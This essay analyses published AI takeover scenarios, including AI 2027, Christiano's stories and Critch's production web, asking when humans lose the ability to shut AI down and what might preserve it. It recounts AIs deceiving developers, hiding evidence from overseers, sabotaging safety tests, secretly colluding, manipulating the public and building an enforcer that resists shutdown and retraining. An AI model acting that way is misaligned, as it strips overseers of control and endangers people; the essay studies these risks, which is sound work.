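| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times, later 70 | No | No |
| Safer-1 | Autumn 2027 | 20 times | Yes | No |
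| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the same as Agent-4 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Not fully, but Safer-2 can | The researchers think so |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No figure | No | The researchers disagree |

Safer-2 is the slowdown's main achievement. Researchers try many ways of training Safer-1, read the reasoning each produces, and compare the goals they find with the ones they wanted. They can do this only because the reasoning is in English. But people can follow the reasoning of OpenBrain's best model for only about three months. Safer-3 uses a design closer to Agent-4's, so OpenBrain relies on Safer-2 to check it, and then lets Safer-3 design Safer-4.

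In April 2028 the human researchers can no longer keep up. AI systems have written most of the tests of Safer-4 and most of the argument that it is safe. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 has the wrong goals, they won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The same argument nearly kept Agent-4 running, but this time there is no leak or vote to stop the company from acting on it.

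### Could anyone withdraw the later models?

In early 2028, a shutdown is probably still possible for a while, because OpenBrain has the only copies of Safer-3 and factories are just beginning to build robots. There is also public support for stopping. In March, AI is the main election issue and most voters want it to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe, so those voters have nobody to vote for.

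The people in charge have also begun to rely on the model's advice. OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on foreign policy. It offers them three options: hold back and let China overtake them, race as hard as possible, or make a deal. The President chooses to race, even though more caution would, in Safer-3's assessment, lower the risk of losing control of its successors. At this stage, he can still choose a more dangerous course than his adviser would like.

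In May the government announces superhuman AI, and the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that has been secretly instructed to improve how people feel about AI. By October many people are losing their jobs, but copies of Safer-4 in government manage the change so well that people are glad to leave. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, wins the election easily.

It is hard to judge how much of this comes from persuasion. People also have good reasons to be happier, including a peace treaty, new medicines every week and the promise of a basic income. But by the autumn the public has stopped asking for the halt to AI that it wanted in the spring, and the AI product itself may be one cause.

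The peace treaty does more than anything else to make withdrawal impossible. DeepCent never slowed down. Its engineers suspected that their model was misaligned but felt unable to stop and check, so they chose a quick method that seemed likely to work. The result, DeepCent-2, is completely misaligned. By June 2028 it advises the Chinese government and is part of the military. It passes safety tests, but the Americans point out that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in the datacentres where they took place.

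In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain, and the two systems divide up the resources of space and design a treaty for people to sign. China's leaders get a cover story, while the White House gets an accurate report. Under the treaty, the two systems together build an AI called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the terms, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once most of the new chips are in place, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

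Crowds in both countries celebrate a peace treaty that neither side can break, but its makers have deliberately removed the means of switching off Consensus-1, which enforces it. If enforcing the treaty comes before all later orders, Consensus-1 would presumably have to refuse an order to take it out of service. *AI 2027* doesn't discuss such an order, because nobody in the scenario gives one.

Around 2030, China's rulers try to suppress pro-democracy protests and discover that they have lost control. Their AI systems sabotage the attempt, and drones help carry out a bloodless coup. The story presents this as good news, and it might be for many Chinese people. But the government is in much the same position as the commanders Christiano describes, who issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

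By then most countries have joined a world government that the United States controls, so rivalry is no longer much of an obstacle to withdrawing from AI. The obstacles are now domestic. AI and robots are on course to do almost everything, and taxing or owning AI companies is set to provide nearly all government revenue, including the money for people's basic incomes. Some people suggest a public debate about whether to live this way. Others propose asking the AI, and still others object that it could talk humanity into anything.

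AI 2027 places whatever control remains with the Oversight Committee, which now has between 10 and 20 members. It says Congress couldn't do much if every AI system in government, industry and the army opposed it. So a small group of executives and officials might still be able to order a withdrawal, if the systems obeyed and the treaty allowed it, but they would be giving up more power than anyone has ever held.

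Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that most people in this future do much better than they expected in 2025. They may be right, on the scenario's assumptions. But everyone's safety then depends on work that a few hundred researchers, with a lot of help from AI, did in about two months in the winter of 2027–28, and nobody can correct any mistakes they made.

### The same luxuries in the race branch

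In the race branch, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. AI 2027's passages on how it feels to depend on AI are in this branch. By December 2027, senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals have access to Agent-5, and nearly all of them talk to it for hours a day. AI 2027 compares losing it to having no laptop and "being abandoned by your best friend". Some officials refuse to use it and lose out to rivals who do.

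According to *AI 2027*, people could probably still pull the plug at that point if they tried, but this is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Access to Agent-5 is expensive and restricted, so most of the country wouldn't miss it yet. But the few people who could order a shutdown would miss it terribly, which is enough to make one unlikely. Agent-5 also knows very well what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none turns up.

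China again offers to stop, this time with large concessions, and most Americans favour negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

From 2028 the two branches look similar. Both have almost the same sentence about workers who are happy to give up their jobs to AI. Both also have booming tax revenue, generous politicians, cures for disease, a treaty between America and China, and new chips that run Consensus-1. In the race branch, Consensus-1 serves two misaligned systems. People trust it more with each week that passes without treachery, until it kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

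Someone living in 2029 would have a hard time telling which branch they were in, because both have prosperity and an AI that behaves well and says it can be trusted. The difference depends on whether OpenBrain's researchers read the goals of Safer-1 and Safer-2 correctly, and by 2029 nobody can check that independently.

### How much luck does the slowdown need?

A common objection to the slowdown ending is that too much has to go right. Agent-3 has to notice the odd test results, an employee has to leak the memo, and two swing members of a committee have to vote for caution. The isolated copies then have to contradict each other, and Agent-4's secret discoveries have to be simple enough for people to understand. Researchers have to produce an aligned model within weeks. After that, China must not start the war it is considering.

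The authors accept most of this. They describe the branch as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they say that its technical assumptions are optimistic. They think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. According to a note in *AI 2027*, they found this ending harder to write than the first because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult start. They say they never offered it as a plan. They endorse slowing down over racing, but not many of the decisions that follow. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and they would like those companies to write ten pages on how they expect it to go.

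That is a fair answer to anyone who mistook the ending for advice. It also makes the ending weak evidence that people could shut down a system like Agent-4 in practice, since the authors wrote a shutdown that worked because they needed one to reach a good outcome.

The other objection is that people get rid of one dangerous system and end up under the control of a committee. A description of a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says the scenario ended either in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2027* itself is less definite and suggests that the committee might give up its power. For example, a member could alert Congress to a plot, and Congress could then demand control of the AI systems. The scenario also argues that the larger the group in control, the more likely some members are to care about outsiders.

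AI 2027 considers it equally plausible that the committee would keep power for itself. Some members would be ambitious, and others might fear what investigators would find out about their past if they stepped down. All of them could ask an AI which ways of seizing power were almost certain to work. AI 2027 expects the members to settle the matter among themselves in 2028, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. If they decided to keep power, they could probably do so indefinitely, and only they could ever shut down the AI that kept them in power.

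By 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, had also changed some of its assumptions. It noted that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, whereas the original story had one far ahead of its American rivals. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind. It lists the discovery and shutdown of Agent-4 as its other main departure from the slowdown ending. A pause as long as the one in the slowdown branch would drop OpenBrain to third place unless the government made the other two companies stop as well.

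The team's dates for superintelligence have also moved later. In the 2025 scenario, it arrives in December 2027 if OpenBrain races and in April 2028 if it slows down. In the team's next major scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without government action, roughly two years later. The near-term forecasts may have held up better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the 2025 scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, although its author, Scott Alexander, isn't a neutral judge because he helped write the forecast.

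A slower pace could make a shutdown both easier and harder. Researchers would have longer to gather evidence against a suspect model. But a company that had something like Agent-4 for a year would probably sell it, and hospitals and banks might be relying on it by the time anyone proved it was lying.

### Plan A and the attempt to keep a way back

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends what governments should do, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the new scenario, the United States and China act early enough to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, which would also keep one merged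 project from controlling everything.

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the steps. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. All training of new models then stops for a time, probably with checks that the chips only run models that already exist. So people keep the AI they have, and only the work on better systems stops. After long negotiations, training starts again under rules that make every leading company publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Secret research like Agent-4's would be harder to hide in such a world, because the people looking for it wouldn't all work for one company.

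To keep progress reversible, the plan relies partly on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Like the nuclear deterrence it is named after, it is meant to discourage countries from breaking the deal, since a country that cheated would stand to lose its chips.

Plan A's agreement is almost the reverse of the 2028 treaty in the slowdown branch, though both depend on America and China controlling each other's chips. In the slowdown branch, two AI systems negotiate the terms, and the new chips keep Consensus-1 in place whatever anyone later decides. In Plan A, governments make the deal before superintelligence exists, and the threat to the chips preserves a way to stop. Kokotajlo's team now recommends keeping the option to stop, which people in its own hopeful ending give up amid general celebration.

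Plan A does less to show that people could cope without AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year under the plan, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A reader of the announcement quoted a footnote in which the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If governments destroyed the chips in 2036, they would be asking people to give up most of that wealth and go back to jobs that hardly anyone had done for years. Governments could stop AI from getting more capable and perhaps return to weaker models, as OpenBrain returned to Agent-3, but the plan's reversibility doesn't seem to extend to running the economy without AI.

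The plan also needs governments to act on warnings. In several of its imagined failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies or a leader decides it is time to race ahead. OpenBrain's leaders did much the same when they ignored their lie detectors. One commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would accept the premise. The commenter thought that most of them see AI and China as unrelated subjects, and that a government that took superintelligence seriously would simply seize the companies.

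Others have asked whether governments that could agree on all this might go further and dismantle the industry that makes the chips. One participant in a discussion of the plan thought this could be as good as Plan A or better, and that the damage outside the AI industry might be modest apart from a huge stock market crash. The difficulty would come later, because a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage in a world that had given up its chips, whereas it wouldn't gain much while everyone else had far more.

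## How do the four compare on when shutdown is lost?

OpenBrain's committee shuts Agent-4 down within weeks of learning that it may be deceiving the company, while people in the production web scenario become certain of the danger only when it is too late to act. The table compares the timing in all four accounts, with a row for each of Christiano's stories. The second column describes the situation around the last time shutdown could have worked, as far as one can tell.

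| Account | What AI already does by then | Last workable moment | Point of recognition | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019) | Much of law enforcement, investment advice and company management | Part I: while people can still tell a good repair from a bad one. Part II: before society becomes unable to recover from many systems failing at once | Part I: possibly never. Part II: during the failure | Inferred |
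| Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) | Runs factories, shipping and construction; handles much of finance, research and weapons design | While people still understand enough to stop everything, and only if countries stop together | Many people are frightened in time, but they never agree to stop | Christiano states that people could stop; the reader must infer when that ended |
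| Critch's production web (2021) | Management in nearly every industry, and a growing share of all work in the web's own firms | Probably while the firms are still replacing their staff | After the firms have become impossible to stop | Late recognition stated; last workable moment inferred |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | No set amount | None given | None given | Neither; they leave tipping points to future research |
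| *AI 2027*, slowdown branch (2025) | AI research and OpenBrain's cybersecurity | Agent-4: probably before it builds Agent-5. Later models: probably before the treaty's new chips are in place | Agent-4: October 2027. AI in general: most voters want a halt in March 2028, but their leaders don't | Events dated; last workable moments inferred |

Another reader could reasonably place the inferred moments earlier or later. Kokotajlo and his co-authors come closest to stating when shutdown is lost, but their date, December 2027, belongs to the race branch.

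### Do people agree to stop in time?

People in the production web agree on what the firms are doing only once nobody can stop them. In three of his versions, Critch uses almost the same sentence to say they realise this "with collective certainty". But governments ground aircraft and ban drugs on much weaker evidence, and some people in the scenario notice sooner. Citizens petition for a shutdown in version 1c, and in version 1d well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance can see how much of the economy the new organisations influence. These organisations start building large, well-defended facilities within six months, and the public becomes certain only in the second year. If an agency's suspicions in the fourth month had been enough to justify action, recognition would have come in time. Critch says it comes too late mainly because governments respond slowly to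 something that seems beneficial.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people are scared while governments could still shut everything down together, but nobody agrees to stop. Later, as their situation gets worse, they become resigned and, for the most part, happy. They had some reason not to act on their fear earlier. While they were building the monitoring systems, they still understood what was going on in the world, a serious problem would probably have led to a report, and they had bigger things to worry about.

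Kulveit and colleagues believed in 2025 that people could still intervene, but warned that the harms may be hard to recognise in advance. One of their charts, based on a simplified model of automation, shows how wages could mislead people. Wages grow at first, so workers who judged by their pay would see nothing wrong in the early years. The later collapse in wages would be hard to miss, though, and it comes before machines have taken over all the work.

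Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the loss of influence sooner by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. But without a known threshold, a government couldn't tell from these figures when to act. If AI made 40% of major corporate decisions in 2032, the government might have ten years left, or it might have run out of time in 2030.

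In the slowdown branch of *AI 2027*, people recognise the danger in time to stop Agent-4, although they pass over an earlier warning. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped from the company, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. The company carries on, as this finding shows only what Agent-2 could do, while the evidence in September concerns what Agent-4 is trying to do.

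A larger withdrawal of AI usually needs more people to agree to it. The October shutdown needs very few. Six committee members are enough to start the slowdown, even though only 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. By March 2028 most voters want AI to stop, but that isn't enough to stop it. People can therefore recognize the danger in time to shut down one model but too late to remove AI from a whole economy, even if everyone learns the same facts on the same day.

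### Is there a single point of no return?

Shutdown probably isn't lost at a single moment. In Christiano's 2021 story, countries lose the option of stopping alone well before they lose the option of stopping together. In AI 2027's slowdown branch, people withdraw Agent-4 but lose the ability to withdraw its successors the following year or soon after.

People might also regain the ability to shut AI down after losing it. In Part II of Christiano's 2019 post, a country that couldn't manage without its AI systems during a war might manage without them a year after the war ended. A hospital that had lost its clerks could train new ones, if it had the money and the time. People living through such a period couldn't know whether they had passed the last moment when shutdown was workable, because that depends on what happens later. So a warning that the world has passed the point of no return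 isn't very informative unless it specifies which systems people can no longer withdraw and who would have to take part in withdrawing them.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories, including Christiano's 2021 story, the two parts of his 2019 post, the slow production web and version 1d. It distinguishes them mainly by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. It also lists when and how a takeover becomes irreversible as a variable, and compares some of the stories on it.

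They find no discrete point at which Part I becomes irreversible. Christiano made a different claim in Part I, that there may be no discrete point at which people generally *agree* that things have gone wrong. The two claims differ because a loss can happen on a definite date without anyone noticing.

Clarke and Martin expect control to be lost sooner in Christiano's 2021 story than in Part I, and sooner still in the production web, because the systems' goals are further from what people want. A system trained to make the world look good has to be able to fool its overseers before it can safely take over, whereas one that only maximises production can turn on people as soon as they can't stop it. In Part II the systems don't need to keep anything looking good, so Clarke and Martin expect them to get out of control earlier than in the other three.

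"Sooner" here means at a lower level of AI ability, not necessarily in an earlier year. The ordering compares the points at which machines could defeat people who tried to take back control. People might lose the practical option of shutdown much earlier, because they may depend on machines that are still too weak to resist them. The ordering therefore shows, at best, the latest point at which shutdown could still be possible.

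Clarke and Martin also expect more small accidents, or worse ones, in the production web than in the 2021 story, and more in the 2021 story than in Part I. If they are right, the people with the least time would also get the clearest warnings. A commenter on their post gives two reasons to be wary of relying on such warnings. If AI systems could plan far ahead from the start, the factory and the auditor in Christiano's story would both expect early fraud to be caught and would wait, so there would be none to discover. Small disasters might also do more harm by damaging trust and institutions than good by alerting people.

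### Would a slower scenario help?

The accounts move at very different speeds, and Kulveit and colleagues give no timescale. Christiano's 2021 story centres on about three years, which he thought a bit fast. Critch dates events in version 1d into its second year but doesn't say when it ends. In the race branch of *AI 2027*, AI takes nine months to go from matching the best human programmers in March 2027 to outperforming people at everything in December.

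These periods are uncertain, and they are only roughly comparable because they start from different events. Kokotajlo and his co-authors allow a fivefold margin in either direction, so a year's progress in 2027 might take ten weeks or five years. Five years would fall within Christiano's range of 3 to 30 years.

Christiano thought his story would be much scarier if progress were far faster. Critch asked his readers not to focus too much on speed, because competitive pressure can produce the same outcome quickly or slowly. He granted that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene than one fought by machines in minutes. But he imagined a slow war in which both sides reluctantly keep building robots that kill people until nobody is left.

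A faster scenario leaves people less time to decide, but it may also leave less time for dependence to form, which would make stopping less disruptive. Suppose a hospital loses a tenth of its remaining clerks each year and needs at least half the original number to go back to paper. It could then go back at any time in the first six and a half years or so. Suppose also that its scheduling software starts doing visible harm halfway through its development, that nobody can switch it off once development is complete, and that the managers take 18 months to decide after they see the harm.

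With these invented numbers, the hospital does best when development takes six years. If development takes two years, the managers see the harm after one year and decide after two and a half, which is six months too late, although more than three-quarters of the clerks are still there. If it takes 20 years, they have plenty of time to decide, but only about a third of the clerks are left when they see the harm. If it takes six years, they decide after four and a half, when the switch still works and 62% of the clerks remain.

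The example assumes that clerks leave at the same rate however fast the software improves, which may be wrong. In version 1d, robotic farms and free houses already meet people's basic needs by about the end of the first year. In the race branch of *AI 2027*, senior officials quickly become so attached to Agent-5 that they would hate to lose it. Still, people probably lose old skills more slowly than they acquire new habits. A farmer who stopped farming last spring could start again next spring if he still had his land and tools, but it would probably be much harder after 20 years.

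A slow scenario gives people more time to learn as well as to decide. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society took decades to become more aware of the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. But they expect AI to create subtler versions of these problems, and perhaps to change culture faster than people can learn to protect themselves.

### Collingridge's dilemma

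David Collingridge described a general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town could easily have kept cars out of its centre in 1905 but had little reason to. By 1965 it had plenty of reasons, but many of its residents had built their lives around driving.

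The production web fits this pattern best. Closing a few automated firms would cause little disruption at first, but people become certain the firms are dangerous only once they depend on them. Even in this scenario, the petitioners in version 1c understand the danger before most people do, so society at that stage lacks agreement more than knowledge.

Part II of Christiano's 2019 post also fits the dilemma fairly well. People know early on that AI systems might seek influence, but they may learn how serious the problem is only from a disaster they can't recover from. Part I fits only the early half. People could easily drop a bad proxy at the start, but they may never find out that they should have.

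Christiano's 2021 story nearly reverses Collingridge's dilemma, because people understand the danger better at the beginning, when AI watchdogs can still explain it to them, than at the end. The dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as they live with it, as they did with lead in petrol. Companies could dispute the evidence about lead, but the lead didn't interfere with blood tests. By contrast, AI systems that control the sensors could interfere with the evidence of harm.

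In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, whether the later half of the dilemma fits depends on how badly people fare. If people could no longer afford food, they would know something had gone wrong and would find it very hard to change, as the dilemma predicts. If they lost their influence but stayed rich, they might never recognise the loss as a harm. The early half doesn't fit perfectly either, since the paper described the danger while people still did most of the work.

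The dilemma does not hold for Agent-4, because OpenBrain gets good evidence against the model while it is still fairly easy to withdraw. The company runs hundreds of thousands of copies before any customer relies on one, so it can learn a lot about the model without making the public depend on it. A developer could try this deliberately by testing new models internally for longer, although OpenBrain loses its lead soon after it stops to investigate. Later models are harder to withdraw, and clear evidence against them may not arrive in time, as in the race branch.

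Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended keeping technologies easy to change even after they had spread. This advice could help even in the stories that don't fit his dilemma, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the harm in advance. A country that kept enough trained people to run its hospitals and power grid without AI could cope with switching it off for a reason nobody had foreseen, as long as the AI did not block the shutdown.

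## Which mechanism blocks shutdown in each scenario?

A country that keeps enough trained people to manage without AI could still fail to switch it off, for instance because a rival keeps its own systems running. Five mechanisms do most of the blocking in these stories:

- Rivalry: whoever stops alone loses to those who carry on.
- Material dependence: stopping cuts off food, power or income.
- Opacity: nobody can tell whether stopping is needed.
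- Loss of leverage: the people who want to stop lack the power to make it happen.
- Contentment: few people want to stop.

Loss of leverage covers both a citizen who can't influence her government and a government whose machines ignore its orders. Most of the scenarios involve all five mechanisms to some degree, so listing them explains little. Asking whether people could switch off the AI if one mechanism were removed explains more.

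### How much does stopping alone cost?

In a hypothetical rivalry, states A and B each start with an economy of size 100. A gives up AI and grows 3% a year, while B keeps it and doubles every year. After three years A has about 109 and B has 800, about 7.3 times as much. Yearly doubling is in line with *AI 2027*, where growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold within a few years. An economy that used to double every twenty years would then double in about eight months. For comparison, the scenario estimates that a car factory takes less than a year to produce about its own weight in cars.

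If both states stop, both have 109 and neither can bully the other. But they are also much poorer than they could have been, so stopping together makes sense only if they fear AI, or each other, more than they want growth. Suppose each state gains 2 points from its own AI growth, loses 8 if it ends up one-seventh the size of its rival, and loses 3 for each state that continues, because either state's AI could endanger both.

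| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −11, B: −1 |
| A carries on | A: −1, B: −11 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A should do whatever B does, whether that is carrying on or stopping. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both states prefer to stop together but each needs to be sure that the other will stop. With these numbers, A should stop only if it is more than 87.5% confident that B will. Inspectors could give A that confidence.

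If being seven times larger than a rival is worth 3 points, a state that carries on while the other stops gets 2 points instead of −1. Each state then does better to carry on whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspection alone won't solve it. Cheating must also carry a penalty of more than 2 points, such as the loss of the cheater's chips.

Both games seem to occur in *AI 2027*. In December 2027 the talks fail partly because neither government trusts the other, so better inspection might have saved the talks. In February 2028 the President picks the strategy labelled "We win, they lose", and inspection would do little to change that choice because the President wants to win.

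*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. So can better information about how capable each team is, since a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. An agreement that made rivals reveal their progress might therefore do harm unless it also limited what they did. Critch cites the paper as an example of a race to the bottom, but adds that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety, so rivalry needn't be equally strong everywhere.

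### How long could people manage?

The next example, also invented, is about dependence. A country holds 90 days' worth of everything its people need. (International Energy Agency members must hold about that much oil, relative to their net imports.) When the country switches AI off, the automated share of its supply stops immediately. People keep the rest going and increase it by 10% a month by training others.

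| Automated share of supply | Months to restore full supply | Reserves needed, in days of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 7 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 35 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 100 |
| 80% | 16.9 | 255 |

The 90-day reserve is enough until automation reaches about 58%. Doubling the reserve raises that limit only to about 73%, because a more automated country has more to rebuild and fewer people who can teach the work. The example also favors the country by assuming that the human-run part works without the automated part, which would be false if AI ran the power grid and people ran the farms.

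An agreement with rivals would not change any entry in this table, but some kinds of dependence become easier to escape when everyone leaves together. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how people get stuck with a technology in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more useful as more people choose it. Small accidents early on can decide which one wins, even if the other would have served people better in the long run. After that, the subsidy needed to get anyone to choose the losing technology keeps growing.

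Suppose each of 100 firms gets 10 points from using human accountants or 8 from using AI accountants, plus 0.1 for every firm that uses the same kind, including itself. If all of them use AI, each gets 18. A firm that switches back to humans by itself gets 10.1, but if all 100 switch back, each gets 20. A firm therefore loses 7.9 points by switching back alone, even though none of the firms is trying to beat the others.

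Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect in culture. Once AI handles much of public conversation, avoiding AI cuts a person off from other people. They think people might even need an AI intermediary for some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

In *Self-Reinforcing Mechanisms in Economics* (1988), Arthur argued that whether people can abandon an entrenched technology depends on why it became more useful as it spread. If the benefit came from everyone using the same thing, people can agree to switch together and keep the benefit. If it came from experience and specialised equipment, they usually lose it when they switch. Much of AI's advantage would probably come from experience and equipment, since a factory designed for robots isn't much use to human workers. Even a country that agreed unanimously to give up AI would have to get through the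 months shown in the table.

### Would an agreement among states bring shutdown back?

Each test below changes one thing in a story, early enough that it could affect the outcome, and leaves everything else the same. The tests for *AI 2027* cover the later models, because people do manage to shut down Agent-4.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a treaty binding the United States and China would remove the military obstacle to stopping while people still understood enough to shut the systems down. It would also let governments adopt expensive safety rules they now reject as bad for competitiveness. Governments might still not choose a shutdown while people were enjoying the boom. The same goes for Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, where cautious states fall behind.

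An agreement would probably help most in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain refuses its alignment team more time in April 2028 because DeepCent is close behind, so a deal in December 2027 could have given the team that time. Under one option, each country registers its advanced chips with the other and encloses them in tamper-resistant boxes that monitor how the chips are used. Both countries would help design the boxes and supervise their installation. They might still hide some datacentres, but these would be too small to compete with the monitored ones. Another option is to question officials with an AI lie detector, but politicians resist this because it would make lying harder.

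Some of the same people have since made an agreement their first recommendation. Axios reports that they want "all major world powers" to make a deal and the United States and China to accept a "verified slowdown". The deal would also have to bind companies, because close American rivals like those in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario could overtake OpenBrain even if China had stopped.

The treaty that the AI systems negotiate in July 2028 is also a verified agreement, but it removes the off-switch. An agreement therefore restores the option of shutdown only if its terms let people use it.

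In the production web scenario, a treaty would stop countries from using lax rules to attract firms. That could work while companies are still replacing their staff. Later, even with the treaty, each government would face citizens who depend on the firms for survival.

Kulveit and colleagues also think limits on AI depend on international coordination. If only some countries give up the economic benefits, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. But their paper treats most such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting around it.

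### Would keeping people in the work be enough?

In the production web scenario, human-run fallbacks would make it much easier for governments to shut the firms down, because fewer citizens would need to fight for the firms in order to eat. Governments would still have to act before the firms fortified their facilities.

Fallbacks also directly address Part II of Christiano's 2019 post, where society can't recover once many AI systems fail together. A country that could run its essential services by hand would have a way to recover, unless the AI systems fought to stop it. An agreement between states would help only indirectly, by letting each state bear the cost of fallbacks without falling behind the others.

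In Christiano's 2021 story, by contrast, the main obstacle to shutdown is dependence on AI for protection rather than food, since most people stay away from most of the automated economy. Any city without automated defences risks attack by drones that steal and kidnap, and human guards would presumably be too slow to stop them. Criminals wouldn't keep to an agreement to take every drone out of service on the same day. If they did, the agreement would help more than a reserve of trained guards, because cities would no longer need the defences.

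In the gradual disempowerment argument, keeping people in the work could restore both their leverage and their ability to cope with a shutdown, but only if the work is real. Engineers who only practise on a simulator could take over the power grid after a shutdown, but they would gain nothing by going on strike because the power would stay on without them. A strike could give leverage to engineers who actually run a third of the grid.

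Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the tax to subsidise human participation in key sectors. This would protect people less than ordinary employment does, since a government that no longer needed the workers could stop paying the subsidy. Wealth may not be a safe substitute for being needed. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

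In *AI 2027*, the treaty prevents people from withdrawing the later models, so fallbacks change little. When the treaty is signed, robots have only just begun to spread, and people could probably still manage without them.

### What if people could understand the systems?

Of these stories, Christiano's 2021 story would change the most if people understood what was happening. For a time, people in it can tell real warnings from bogus ones. If they always could, the owner of the pump factory and the government would find out what the unfamiliar machines were for. Part I would change in a similar way, because people could still tell good repairs from bad ones.

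Understanding the danger would also weaken rivalry. In the payoff table, each state loses 3 points for every state that carries on. That figure depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be. If both learned that the true loss was more than 10 points, each would do better to stop even if the other didn't, because falling behind, though terrible, would be less bad than the added danger of carrying on.

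A reader of the debate between Christiano and Critch described a hopeful possibility in which honest AI systems with slightly wrong goals stay under control as long as institutions keep watching them and competition stays mild. The reader pointed out that people try this kind of oversight in Christiano's 2021 story, and it works for a while before it fails. A key question is whether vigilance can keep working, because if it can't, more inspectors would only postpone the failure.

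Part II of the 2019 post also depends on opacity. If people could recognise systems that act helpful only to gain influence, they would refuse to deploy them, and a shutdown might never become urgent.

The effect is less clear in the production web. People become certain too late, so earlier understanding could give them a chance to act while former workers can still come back. But the regulators in version 1c get detailed reports and are still undercut by countries with looser rules, and company directors knowingly accept less control to keep up. More information doesn't help these regulators and directors because they already understand what is happening but feel unable to stop.

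Understanding helps even less in the gradual disempowerment scenario, because citizens might see exactly how they lost their influence but have none left to win it back with.

In *AI 2027*, shutdown depends on whether the people who control the model believe the evidence against it. American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them access to the model, but China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. If those leaders could read DeepCent-2's thoughts, they would probably switch it off. Safer-4 is aligned in this story, so its researchers would find a good reason to keep it running if they read its thoughts.

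### What if the systems shared their users' aims?

An AI system that shares its user's aims would warn the user of danger and shut down when told to. This would prevent the ending of Christiano's 2021 story and the takeover in Part II. A country still couldn't safely stop while its rivals carried on, but it would have much less need to.

If the production web's systems serve owners who want to stay alive, Christiano and Shulman seem right that the owners would get enough warning to act. If the systems serve people who care only about power, their obedience makes things worse for everyone else. In both cases, citizens would still depend on the firms for food, so a late shutdown would still be hard.

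Kulveit and colleagues claim that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". This is a weaker condition than sharing a user's aims, because a system could do every task as specified and say nothing while its user lost influence. A system that shared the user's aims would speak up. This distinction supports critics such as Greenblatt, who expect people with aligned AI to protect their own power. But many users would be companies and ministries, and their AI could be perfectly loyal to them without helping a citizen who wanted it switched off.

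In *AI 2027*, people lose the ability to withdraw AI even though Safer-4 is aligned. It reports its secret negotiations accurately to the White House, which accepts the treaty. The misalignment of DeepCent-2, the other party to the deal, could explain this outcome. But two loyal systems serving governments that distrusted each other would also have a reason to build an enforcer that neither government could switch off, because a treaty is more credible if nobody can cancel it.

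The table gives the result of each change on its own.

| Scenario | Verified agreement among states | Human-run fallbacks | AI people can understand | AI that shares its users' aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 Part I and 2021 story | Possible again, but people may not choose it | Little change | Probably yes | Yes, if states stop together |
| Christiano, 2019 Part II | Only indirectly | Yes, unless the systems resist | Probably yes | Yes |
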